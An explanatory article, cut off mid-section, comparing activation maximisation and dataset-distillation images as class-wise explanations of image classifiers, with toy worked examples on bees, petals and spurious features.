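# Class-wise explanations from synthetic images and activation maximisation: what each reveals about an image classifier

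## Background: pictures that explain a whole class

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "bee", "hummingbird" and "sports car". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which pass a picture through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled photographs sets the numbers used in this arithmetic, called weights, and a network usually has millions of them. A person can learn almost nothing from reading the weights about why some pictures are classified as "bee". One family of explanation methods therefore uses an optimiser (a procedure that changes numbers step by step to improve a chosen quantity) to compute an image for each class, meant to show how the network treats the class as a whole. Different methods can produce very different images for the same network and class, largely because they give the optimiser different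 tasks.

ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in this field, has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training pictures in its 2013 competition version. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) point out that its bee pictures often show flowers, usually much larger than the bee. They also found that flower features raise a classifier's confidence in "bee" even when there is no bee. Bees are therefore a useful running example for asking what a picture of a class should look like if it is meant to show what the network does.

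### From pixels to class scores

A colour picture enters the network as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. By the last layer but one these numbers work as features: measurements that rise and fall with petals, stripes or fur, though many have no everyday name. The final layer turns the features into one number per class, the class score (or logit). Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write it as a weighted sum,

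$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k,$$

where $\phi_j(x)$ is the $j$-th feature of image $x$, $w_{kj}$ is the weight that connects this feature to class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. Their network has 2,048 features at this point. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

A toy version with invented numbers fits on a line. Let each feature be the share of the frame that something covers: $s$ for a bee's striped body, $p$ for petals, $h$ for a hummingbird's body, $c$ for a car. The scores are

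$$S_{\text{bee}} = 8s + 3p, \qquad S_{\text{hummingbird}} = 8h + 2p, \qquad S_{\text{car}} = 2c.$$

A typical bee photograph in this world is mostly flower, with $p = 0.8$ and $s = 0.1$. Its bee score is 3.2, its hummingbird score is 1.6 and its car score is 0. Petals contribute 2.4 of the 3.2 points, even though a patch of stripes adds far more to the bee score than a patch of petals of the same size.

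The softmax function converts scores into probabilities by raising the constant $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The typical bee photograph comes out at about 80% bee, 16% hummingbird and 3% car. A class's probability can change even when its score doesn't. If all the petals are removed and stripes cover 0.4 of the frame, the bee score is still 3.2, but the hummingbird score drops to 0 and the bee probability rises to 92%. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explained that they optimised the class score instead of the softmax probability because an optimiser can raise the probability of one class by suppressing the others. They also tried optimising the probability, and the resulting images were less visually distinct.

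### Two gradients

A gradient gives the rate at which an output changes as each number we can adjust increases slightly. In a classifier, these numbers can be the weights or the pixels of the input image. Back-propagation computes the gradient for either set by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer.

Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them in small steps, so that the correct class becomes more probable for each fixed photograph. To compute a class picture, Simonyan and colleagues kept the trained weights fixed and used the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image.

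If we treat the toy classifier's features as pixels, the gradient of the bee score with respect to the image is 8 for stripes and 3 for petals, whatever the photograph. The gradient with respect to the weights is the content of the photograph, which for the typical bee photograph is 0.1 for stripes and 0.8 for petals. (The usual training loss multiplies this second gradient by one minus the bee probability, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.) Following the first gradient therefore adds mostly stripes to the image, while a training step on the typical photograph strengthens the petal weight eight times as much as the stripe weight.

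The petal weight would end up smaller because flowers also appear in photographs of other classes, such as hummingbirds. Whenever the network gives a hummingbird photograph with flowers some probability of being a bee, training lowers the petal weight for "bee". Neuhaus and colleagues describe this overlap between bees and hummingbirds in ImageNet. The trained weights therefore reflect what separates the classes, which can differ a good deal from what takes up most of the image.

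### One prediction or a whole class

A local explanation concerns a single input. An early example is the saliency map, which Simonyan and colleagues also proposed. The method computes the pixel gradient of the class score once for a photograph and marks the pixels where the gradient is large. The map may highlight the insect's back in one bee photograph and the flower in another.

At the other extreme, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, define a global explanation as one that specifies the output for every possible input in an intuitive way. If the input were two numbers, a plot of the boundary between the classes would be enough. A 224 by 224 pixel colour picture has 150,528 numbers, and Wagner and colleagues consider a global explanation practically impossible for such data.

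A class-wise explanation sits between the two. It should apply from one picture to the next, at least within a class, without covering everything the network could do. In *Understanding via exemplification in XAI*, the philosopher Sara Mann (2024) describes the aim as understanding why a given classifier assigns certain images to a class, and argues that this requires a stated dependence between image features and the class. Someone who understands the dependence can judge pictures that were not in the explanation. Local maps do not support this step, she argues, because they do not show how far the highlighted features apply elsewhere. This problem is not visible in the toy classifier, because its image gradient is 8 and 3 everywhere and one local explanation works for every picture. In a deep network, the gradient changes from picture to picture.

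Mann also acknowledges the limits of a single image. A robin's upper parts may be grey, olive or brown, and one picture cannot show all three. A varied class may need dozens of pictures, and even those may not be enough. This is a reason to use methods that compute several images per class.

### What the optimiser has to find

Researchers commonly optimise images for one of three purposes. Activation maximisation searches for the input that raises the class score most, with the model's weights fixed. A representation set is one or a few synthetic images per class, optimised to replace the class's training data. A class-wise pattern is a small set of pixels that makes the model predict the class when pasted onto images of other classes.

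Activation maximisation also produces a synthetic image for each class, so comparing "synthetic images" with "activation maximisation" means comparing two objectives. The invited talk *Generating Class-wise Visual Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, given at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, presents the representation set as an answer to the shortage of class-wise explanations. This is a fair criticism of local methods, but it overlooks activation maximisation. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, build the class-wise pattern from pixels selected from an existing image, often a photograph, so the pattern need not be entirely synthetic. They still call it class-wise because the selection depends on how the model has learned the entire class.

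Behind these objectives lie separate questions about the model, and the toy classifier gives each of them a different answer.

The model responds most to a frame full of stripes, though no training picture looks anything like one. That frame has a bee score of 8, compared with 3 for a frame full of petals and 3.2 for the typical photograph.

*What did the model learn from typical members of the class?* Here the answer is a large flower with a small striped insect on it, and three quarters of the score comes from the flower. This question is harder to define than the other two because it concerns the training data as well as the model. An image can summarise the photographs well and still include things that don't affect the network's score.

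*What suffices to change the prediction* depends on the starting picture. A car that covers half the frame has a car score of 1.0. Adding petals over another four tenths of the frame, without hiding the car, gives a bee score of 1.2 and a hummingbird score of 0.8, so the prediction changes to "bee". A picture of a hummingbird ($h = 0.3$) among flowers ($p = 0.6$) has a hummingbird score of 3.6 and a bee score of 1.8. As long as the bird stays uncovered, adding petals cannot change this prediction, since even filling the last tenth of the frame with them gives a hummingbird score of 3.8 and a bee score of 2.1. Painting stripes over half of the existing petals does change it, because the bee score rises to 3.3 and the hummingbird score falls to 3.0.

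A feature can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary for it. The typical bee photograph is still classified as "bee" without the petals, because the bee score is 0.8 and the others are 0. It is also classified as "bee" with the petals but without the insect, by 2.4 to 1.6. Wagner and colleagues make this distinction in their local explanations. One version finds the smallest region that preserves the output, and another finds the smallest region whose deletion changes it. In their experiments, the deletion version generally marked fewer pixels. A class picture that shows a sufficient feature may therefore reveal little about which features are necessary.

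### Decision rules and faithfulness

An explanation should describe the model's decision rule, which is how its prediction depends on features of its input. For the toy classifier, the three formulas are the whole rule. For a real network, nobody can write the rule in a form a person could understand, and high accuracy does not show which rule the network learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or position. A small fully connected network learned the position rule, so it did well on new pictures of the same kind but no better than random guessing when the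 shapes appeared elsewhere.

Position was a shortcut here, a feature that predicts the class in the training data without being part of the object. Flowers can be a similar shortcut for bees. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature "harmful" only if it triggers the class when the class object is absent. The toy classifier's petals are harmful by that standard, since it labels a flower without an insect "bee". Their real example is the hummingbird feeder, which is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training pictures and partly visible in another 15%. Four ImageNet models classified photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", in some cases even when bees were sitting on the feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues identified 322 spurious features in 233 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They validated examples on real photographs, so the finding does not depend on interpreting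 synthetic images.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it is true of the model, regardless of how it looks to a person. The standard statement of this idea comes from research on language. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that people should not judge faithfulness by looking at explanations, because anyone who needs the explanation doesn't already understand the model and can only compare the explanation with their own idea of what the model ought to do. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this distinction, along with Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that researchers can only approach faithfulness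 through proxies, each with its own assumptions.

This applies strongly to class pictures, because people recognise things in them so quickly. Suppose one method returns a sharp picture of a bee and another returns a blurry one of petals with a few dark bands. For the toy classifier, the blurry picture better shows where a typical photograph gets its score, but most viewers would trust the sharp one.

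A picture can also look recognisable because of something other than the model. Following the pixel gradient of an ordinary network usually produces what looks like noise, so many methods add an image prior, a constraint that keeps the result close to what real images look like. Mann notes that strong constraints bring in correlated features, so the viewer can no longer tell which parts of the image matter to the classifier. The flowers that Augustin and colleagues found are an example. Their method edits a photograph until the classifier assigns it to the target class, and an image generator keeps the edit realistic. The generator had no class labels, which suggests that the flowers came from a classifier. It is less clear which one, because for two of the three networks the method also used the gradient of a separate network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input. The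 method held the combined direction within 30 degrees of the original network's own gradient. This is decent evidence that flowers raise the bee score in all three networks, but weaker evidence that the two ordinary networks would have produced flowers of that shape and size unaided.

It is also a mistake to dismiss an image because it looks like noise. If the noise raises the class score, it shows something the network responds to, even if it doesn't help predict how the network handles photographs. Conversely, in *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks whose optimised images showed arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while the networks handled natural photographs almost exactly as before.

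So it makes little sense to call a class picture faithful without saying which claim it is meant to support. The frame full of stripes correctly shows what produces the toy classifier's highest bee score, but as an explanation of why a typical bee photograph gets its label, it is wrong about three quarters of the score.

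## Activation maximisation of a class score

In most versions of activation maximisation, the optimiser raises the class score minus a penalty:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; S_c(x) - \lambda R(x).$$

$S_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ for image $x$. The penalty $R(x)$ grows as the image departs from what the researcher considers reasonable, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Simonyan and colleagues used the squared norm $\|x\|^2$, the sum of the squared pixel values, as the penalty.

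### The loop

The search is gradient ascent, and it runs as follows.

1. Choose a starting image. Simonyan and colleagues began with zeros, which for their network meant the average training picture, because they had subtracted that average from every photograph. Others start from random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and read off the class score.
3. Back-propagate from the score to the pixels to get the gradient.
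4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction of its gradient, and apply the penalty.
5. Repeat until the score stops rising or a set number of steps has passed.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, write steps 3 and 4 as a single update,

$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $r$ is an operation that tidies the image a little, such as a slight blur. This form allows operations that don't correspond to any penalty $R$.

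The loop stops at an image that no small change improves, though a better one may exist elsewhere. The penalty also affects what the image contains. In the toy classifier, the frame full of stripes has the highest bee score, 8. With a squared-norm penalty and $\lambda = 5.5$, the optimiser instead maximises $8s + 3p - 5.5(s^2 + p^2)$, and the best image is 73% stripes and 27% petals, with a bee score of 6.6. The classifier is the same, but each further patch of stripes increases the penalty by more than the last, so at some point adding a few petals improves the objective more than adding stripes.

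Researchers first applied the method to hidden units, the numbers inside a network, and later to class scores. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) used it on networks trained without labels on handwritten digits and small patches of photographs. They used no penalty term, but rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the training examples. For a unit in the first layer, whose response is a weighted sum of the pixels, the result is proportional to the weights. For deeper units they tried nine random starts each and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. This no longer held when they enlarged the photographic patches from 12 by 12 to 20 by 20 pixels, and they doubted that each unit would still have one simple picture on larger images. Simonyan and colleagues then applied the method to full-size photographs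 and class scores, where the labels determine which output unit belongs to which class.

### Where the noise comes from

Without a penalty, the loop raises the score quickly, but the image looks like static. The Fourier transform helps describe this static by rewriting an image as a sum of waves of light and dark. Each wave has a frequency (how often it alternates across the picture), a magnitude (how strong the contrast is) and a phase (where the light bands fall). Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, which represent broad changes from one region to another, while unpenalised images also have a great deal in the high frequencies, where brightness flips from pixel to pixel.

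Part of the reason is that noise can raise a score with only small changes to the pixel values. Yosinski and colleagues point to earlier work on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small deliberate changes that fool a network. That work explained the effect by networks' almost linear response to small changes. Slightly changing each of 150,528 pixel values in the direction that raises the score can then add up to a large increase.

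Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest that the nudges favour fine detail because of how the network compensates for weak responses to fine edges. The first layer contains filters for both coarse and fine edges. On ImageNet photographs, the five lowest-frequency edge filters had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five highest-frequency ones. The second layer may therefore need larger weights on fine edges for them to have an effect. Back-propagation multiplies by the same weights, so the pixel gradient would exaggerate fine detail.

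Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, attribute more of the noise to layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring values (strided convolutions and pooling). In the backward pass, these layers give neighbouring pixels gradients of unequal size, in a checkerboard pattern. They say they don't fully understand the noise, and later evidence suggests it varies with the type of network. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, optimised images for all 1,000 ImageNet class scores of a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that cuts the picture into patches. The images had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs, even with the remedies Olah and colleagues had recommended. Fel and colleagues did not see this excess in the older networks LeNet and VGG.

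### What each remedy removes

A row of eight pixels, each $+1$ or $-1$, shows how the remedies differ. Each of two detectors multiplies every pixel by a corresponding weight and adds up the products. The fine detector has the weights $+-+-+-+-$ and the coarse one has $++++----$. Each gives its highest output, 8, when the row matches its weights.

A norm penalty is the same for both rows, since the squared pixel values sum to 8 in each. It does stop a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture, which is why Yosinski and colleagues used it.

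A smoothness penalty can distinguish them. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which come to 14 for the fine row and 2 for the coarse one. Blurring the image during the ascent has a similar effect. But the outline of a real object is also an abrupt change between neighbouring pixels, so both methods soften edges that the network may rely on. Some researchers instead use a bilateral filter, which blurs the image but preserves strong edges.

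Random shifts discourage fine detail without penalising it directly. If each row moves one pixel to the right, with the last pixel reappearing at the front, the fine detector's output falls from 8 to $-8$, while the coarse detector's falls from 8 to 4. Averaged over the shifted and unshifted copies, the fine row scores 0 and the coarse row 6, so an optimiser that has to raise this average favours the coarse row. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

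Olah and colleagues also used a Fourier parametrisation, in which the optimiser adjusts the waves that make up the image instead of its pixels. Each wave has a multiplier $w$, larger for low frequencies, so that all the waves start with comparable energy. In plain gradient ascent, $w$ applies twice, first when the gradient passes back to the wave and again when the wave's change passes forward to the image. A coarse wave with $w = 4$ therefore moves 16 times as far per step as a fine wave with $w = 1$ and the same pixel gradient. The parametrisation can still produce every image, and it doesn't change any image's score. Olah and colleagues could not settle whether it only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different images. The score was still rising slowly after very long runs, which suggests that the parametrisation only affects speed. But with all other remedies switched off,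 it seemed to reduce the noise, which suggests that it also affects which images the search finds.

Fel and colleagues replaced the multipliers with a hard limit. Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over a set of natural images and lets the optimiser change only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\, S_c\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big), \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{photographs}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|.$$

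$\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $\tau$ is a random change to the image, here a crop and some added noise. The optimiser can move the waves around until they line up into edges and shapes, but it cannot change their magnitudes. The total energy of an image depends only on these magnitudes, so fixing them also fixes the norm, as Erhan and colleagues did, and removes the need for $\lambda$. Fel and colleagues justify fixing the magnitudes by experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly from phase. They stress that MACO needs no generative model, but it still imposes a mild image prior because $r$ comes from photographs.

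Their tests on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, show the trade-off involved in making the images more realistic. The distances below are measured in the network's intermediate layers, between each optimised image and ImageNet photographs of its class, so a lower distance means the image is more like the photographs. The MACO rows are for images without the optional mask that fades unimportant regions.

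| Method | Distance from the class's photographs | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with crops and noise | 617.9 | 5.05 |
| MACO without them | 707.3 | 11.7 |
| Fourier parametrisation with random transformations | 673.3 | 3.22 |
| Fourier parametrisation without them | 735.9 | 12.4 |

Published images usually score far below the maximum. For both MACO and the older method, removing the random changes more than doubled the score and took the image further from the photographs. When each method uses its full set of remedies, MACO's images score higher and are closer to the photographs. Participants in a study also predicted the networks' responses better with MACO's images.

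Fel and colleagues also showed the images to six other classifiers. VGG16, for instance, recognised 90% of the MACO images optimised for a ResNet, compared with 20% of those from the Fourier method. This is good evidence that the MACO images contain features many networks share. It is weaker evidence that they are faithful to the ResNet, because other networks would be less likely to recognise an image that showed a quirk of the ResNet alone. Similarly, the paper concedes that showing a spurious feature may require an image whose frequencies are unlike those of photographs, and that such an image would score worse on the paper's measures of realism.

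Choosing the settings by eye has a similar weakness. Yosinski and colleagues generated images with 300 random combinations of decay, blur and two kinds of clipping, which set unimportant pixels to zero, and kept four combinations that gave recognisable pictures in different styles. The four gorilla pictures differ a good deal, some showing broad shapes and others only sparse outlines. Yosinski and colleagues sensibly recommend looking at all four together, but judging pictures by whether people recognise them tests how plausible they look. If a network had learned an odd rule for "gorilla", its pictures might have been unrecognisable with every setting.

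### Raising the score or the probability

Simonyan and colleagues' objection to the softmax probability, that it can rise when rival classes lose points, shows up in the gradient. For the logarithm of the probability $P_c$, which rises and falls with $P_c$ itself,

$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k\,\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}.$$

The first term is the gradient of the class score. The second is an average of the gradients of all the class scores, weighted by their current probabilities. Starting from a blank image, the toy classifier gives each of its three classes a probability of one third, and the two objectives ask for different changes:

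| Feature | Gradient of the bee score | Gradient of the log bee probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 8 | 5.3 |
| Petals | 3 | 1.3 |
| Hummingbird body | 0 | −2.7 |
| Car | 0 | −0.7 |

The bee score does not depend on the hummingbird score, but the bee probability rises when the hummingbird score falls. Maximising the probability can therefore make the image less like a hummingbird, and when zero represents the average picture, the image can contain a negative amount of a feature. Petals also become less useful relative to stripes, because they raise the hummingbird score too. With 1,000 classes, the optimiser can raise the bee probability by lowering any of the 999 other scores, and a pattern that lowers one of them need not resemble anything.

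The probability also flattens out as the score rises. Stripes over half of the frame give the toy classifier a bee probability of 96.5%. Filling the whole frame doubles the score from 4 to 8 but adds less than four percentage points to the probability, so even a small penalty would stop the ascent early.

Olah and colleagues agree that maximising class scores gives better-looking pictures than maximising probabilities, but they question the standard explanation. They suggest that the softmax may just be hard to optimise through. They tried a reformulation that had eased this problem in work on adversarial examples, and it did no better than the raw probability. This counts a little against the idea that optimisation is the problem, though one failed fix doesn't rule it out. They add that maximising the probability becomes reasonable with a very strong image prior.

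Maximising the class score produces better-looking images, but that doesn't make them more faithful explanations. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score, and an image optimised for one class's score ignores the scores of the others. The image for "bee" would contain just as many petals if every other class responded to petals equally strongly, even though petals would then not help the classifier choose "bee".

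### Dumbbells with arms

The best-known class pictures come from *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They started from random noise and adjusted it to raise the network's response for one class at a time, while constraining the image to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues concluded that the network had failed to isolate what makes something a dumbbell, and suggested that it might never have been trained on one without an arm holding it.

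The first half of this is well supported. A rule about neighbouring pixels has no information about arms, so the arms must have come from the trained network. Ascent added them because arm-like patterns raised the dumbbell score of the image as it was at that point. An optimised image can support this sort of claim because it shows a direction in which the score rises.

They offer the explanation about the training data as a guess, with a "maybe". Arms would be useful evidence for "dumbbell" if they appeared in most dumbbell photographs and in few photographs of other classes, and the optimised picture could look the same whether 60% or 100% of the dumbbell photographs included them. Anyone with access to the training set could settle this by counting the dumbbell photographs that show arms.

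The pictures also don't show that the network needs the arm. It might recognise a dumbbell on a rack from the metal discs alone, just as the toy classifier recognises a bee without petals. Because the pictures contain both an arm and a dumbbell, they also don't show whether an arm alone would be enough, which Neuhaus and colleagues' definition of a harmful spurious feature requires. Testing the network on photographs of dumbbells on racks and of empty-handed weightlifters would answer these questions. An even easier check would be to erase the arm from the optimised picture and see how far the score drops. The post reports none of these tests, but its pictures are valuable for suggesting what to test, since few people would have thought of arms beforehand.

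Olah and colleagues make a more ambitious claim for the method. They argue that optimisation separates the things that cause a unit's response from those that merely accompany the causes, while photographs that activate the unit strongly contain both. This is a real advantage over collecting top-scoring photographs, but "cause" here means a cause of the score. Arms appear with dumbbells in the world, and once training has given them weight in the dumbbell score, they are a cause of that score. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage also shrinks as the image prior gets stronger.

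### Several routes to one class

A single image per class also leaves out other patterns that raise the score. Suppose a grocery-store score is $\max(5a, 4b)$, where $a$ is the share of the frame covered by produce and $b$ the share covered by a storefront. The highest-scoring image is all produce. But if the ascent starts from an image with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$, the storefront term is larger (2 against 1), so the gradient for produce is zero and the search ends with a frame full of storefront and a score of 4. Both images correctly show what raises the score, and the starting point determines which one the search produces.

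Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, built a method on this dependence. They recorded the 4,096 numbers that each of a class's roughly 1,300 training photographs produced in a late layer of the network. After compressing these to two dimensions, they sorted the photographs into ten clusters, averaged the 15 photographs nearest to the centre of each cluster and began a separate ascent from each average. For "bell pepper" this gave a single red pepper on white, a group of red ones, yellow ones, and green ones on the plant or on a cutting board. For "grocery store" it gave rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the front of the shop seen from the car park. Ascent from a single start tends to blend these variations, and Simonyan and colleagues had already noted that their pictures combined different aspects of a class in one image.

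The network assigned some of the grocery-store images to other classes. It ranked "custard apple" first for one and "fig" first for another, with "grocery store" second for both. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to training photographs of produce that could carry either label. It also follows from the objective, which raises the score of one class without limiting the others. The network can therefore assign an image optimised for one class to another, at least when the penalty and the starting image keep the target class's score low.

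The ten images are not a complete list of routes. The number ten was a choice, and the clusters come from the training photographs, so a route that appears in no photograph has no cluster to start from. The averages used as starting points may also leave traces in the results. If an image starts out green, the green in the result is only partly evidence about the network.

Olah and colleagues thought this approach had limited success and proposed a method that needs no photographs. It optimises several images at once, with an extra term that rewards differences between them. They measure difference by comparing which features of a chosen layer occur together in each image. One unit seemed, from its single optimised image, to detect the tops of dogs' heads, but it responded mostly to fur-like texture, and the photographs that activated it included a spoon with a similar colour and texture.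 The extra term can also add details unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes. They demonstrated the method on hidden units, so it is less clear how well the term separates the different ways an image can score highly for a class.

### Concept directions in 2025

Researchers continue to refine the method and use it as a diagnostic. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents MACO as the modern form of feature visualisation, the usual name for activation maximisation when the target may be any part of a network. But the paper itself introduces MACO, so its description is little evidence of how many others have adopted the method.

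A more telling use is Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, published in November. Their subject is concept directions. A concept such as "car" or "horse" may correspond to a particular combination of the numbers in a hidden layer, and researchers look for that combination by training a small linear classifier on the layer's responses to pictures with and without the concept. A class score has much the same form, as a weighted sum of the final features, so activation maximisation carries over easily. The objective here is

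$$x^* = \arg\max_x \frac{f_l(x)\cdot v}{\|f_l(x)\|},$$

where $f_l(x)$ is the layer's response to the image and $v$ the concept direction. Dividing by the length of the response prevents the optimiser from succeeding merely by making every number larger. To suppress noise, the study used the random transformations from Olah and colleagues.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared two kinds of concept direction in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. One kind was trained as a classifier, to detect only whether the concept is somewhere in the picture, and the other was trained on segmentations, to match an outline of where it is. They show optimised images for six concepts. The images for the classifier directions contained more background, with more water around boats, more road around cars, and more grass or hay around horses.

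They judged this by eye on a handful of concepts, but the study's quantitative results also support it. For each of 148 concepts, they collected pictures that the classifier had accepted even though they lacked the concept, and trained a second classifier to detect what those pictures had in common, without showing it any positive examples. On real test pictures, it reached an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for the ordinary classifier, and the two classifiers' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean identical). When they subtracted the shared component from the "car" direction and optimised again, much of the vegetation and road disappeared from the image. This goes further than the dumbbell pictures, because they tested the suspected feature by changing the direction.

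The same study found that the directions for "building" and some other concepts often responded to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps as a rough test for sky and hence for an outdoor scene. Maps of which parts of individual photographs contributed to the prediction showed this pattern, which optimised images do not easily reveal.

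## Synthetic images that stand in for a class's training data

Activation maximisation needs a trained network whose class score it can raise. Dataset distillation, proposed by Wang, Zhu and colleagues in 2018, came out of attempts to reduce the computation needed for training. It replaces a large labelled dataset with a few synthetic images, optimised so that a network trained only on them does nearly as well on new photographs as one trained on the full dataset. If a single image could replace the 1,300 or so bee photographs in ImageNet, it might also show what a network learns from them.

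### Matching the push on the weights

The most direct version of the problem has two levels. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, write it as

$$X_s^* = \arg\min_{X_s} L\big(F_{\theta_s}(X_r), Y_r\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \theta_s = \arg\min_{\theta} L\big(F_\theta(X_s), Y_s\big).$$

$X_r$ and $Y_r$ are the real photographs and their labels, $X_s$ and $Y_s$ are the synthetic images and their labels, and $F_\theta$ is a network with weights $\theta$. The loss $L$ is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The second part of the formula describes training a network on the synthetic images. The first part measures that network's loss on the real photographs, which the optimiser reduces by changing the synthetic pixels. Calculating how each pixel affects this loss requires back-propagating through the entire training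 run, which is computationally demanding.

Gradient matching, which Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen published in 2021, compares single training steps instead:

$$X_s^* = \arg\min_{X_s} D\big[\nabla_\theta L(F_\theta(X_s), Y_s),\; \nabla_\theta L(F_\theta(X_r), Y_r)\big].$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart the two gradients are. The hope is that if the synthetic images keep changing the weights in the same direction as the photographs do, training on either set will produce similar weights. One round of the search looks like this.

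1. Hold the network's weights at some value $\theta$.
2. Run a batch of real photographs through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
3. Do the same for the synthetic images.
4. Compute the mismatch $D$.
5. Back-propagate the mismatch to the synthetic pixels, which means differentiating the gradient from step 3 a second time, and move the pixels a small step in the direction that reduces it.
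6. Repeat with other weights, since images that match the photographs at one setting may not match them at another.

The method changes the pixels by gradient steps, as in activation maximisation, but never checks whether the image has a high class score. An image could therefore score modestly for "bee" and still be an excellent training example.

What ends up in the image depends on which photographs are in the batch. For the final layer, the gradient for the weights of class $k$ is

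$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(P_k(x_i) - y_{ik}\big)\,\phi(x_i),$$

where $\phi(x_i)$ is the list of features of photograph $i$, $P_k(x_i)$ is the probability the network gives class $k$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 if the photograph belongs to that class and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network is untrained and gives every class about the same probability. If the batch contains only bees, the gradient for the bee weights is proportional to the average features of the bee photographs, including any grass or sky. If it contains all classes in equal numbers, the gradient is proportional to the difference between the average over all classes and the average over bees. Features that are equally common everywhere then cancel. Flowers, which only some classes share, remain.

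According to Yang and colleagues, the original form of gradient matching works one class at a time. *Dataset Condensation with Contrastive Signals* (2022) reports that when much of the training data is irrelevant to the task, class-by-class matching can produce a worse training set than randomly chosen photographs. The paper attributes this failure to the missing contrast between classes and changes the loss to restore it. The contrast matters just as much for explanation, because a bee image matched only to bee photographs may contain a lot of grass that doesn't help separate bees from other classes.

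### The proposal to read them as explanations

Minhao Cheng of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave the 2023 ICLR workshop talk on representation sets, according to the workshop's list of talks, headed *Trustworthy Machine Learning in Medical Imaging*. His abstract defines a representation set as a set of inputs that shows what a model has learned about each class. He proposes using these sets to analyse what models learn from different training procedures and to diagnose failures, for example by revealing the trigger in a backdoored model.

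Several objectives could serve the aim in this definition, and dataset distillation supplies some of them. But the abstract describes the explanation as one of each class "learned in the training procedure", which covers both the knowledge in the finished weights and what the network learned from the photographs during training, and these can differ. Suppose a network first learns to associate flowers with bees and later learns to discount the flowers. An image optimised to reproduce what the network learned early on would show flowers prominently, and would mislead anyone who used it to predict what the finished network does.

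A stronger objection is that a distilled image is mainly a summary of the training data. A well-chosen set of photographs could also be good training material without explaining a classifier. Whether the objection holds depends on which weights the method uses and how much the image changes when the network changes but the data stay the same.

### One image per class for a fixed backbone

*Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann, 2025) provides the best evidence on both points. Its method, Linear Gradient Matching, applies to a network whose lower layers, called the backbone, have already learned features and no longer change. Only the linear probe needs training. It is a single layer of weights, like the final layer in the class-score formula, that turns the backbone's features into class scores.

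The experiments used four backbones: CLIP, DINO-v2, EVA-02 and MoCo-v3. All four are vision transformers of similar size that learned their features without class labels. CLIP, for instance, learned from images paired with captions.

At each step the method draws a new probe $W$ at random, computes the training loss on a batch of photographs and on the synthetic images, and compares the gradients of the two losses:

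$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}} = 1 - \cos\!\left(\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{real}}}{\partial W},\; \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{syn}}}{\partial W}\right).$$

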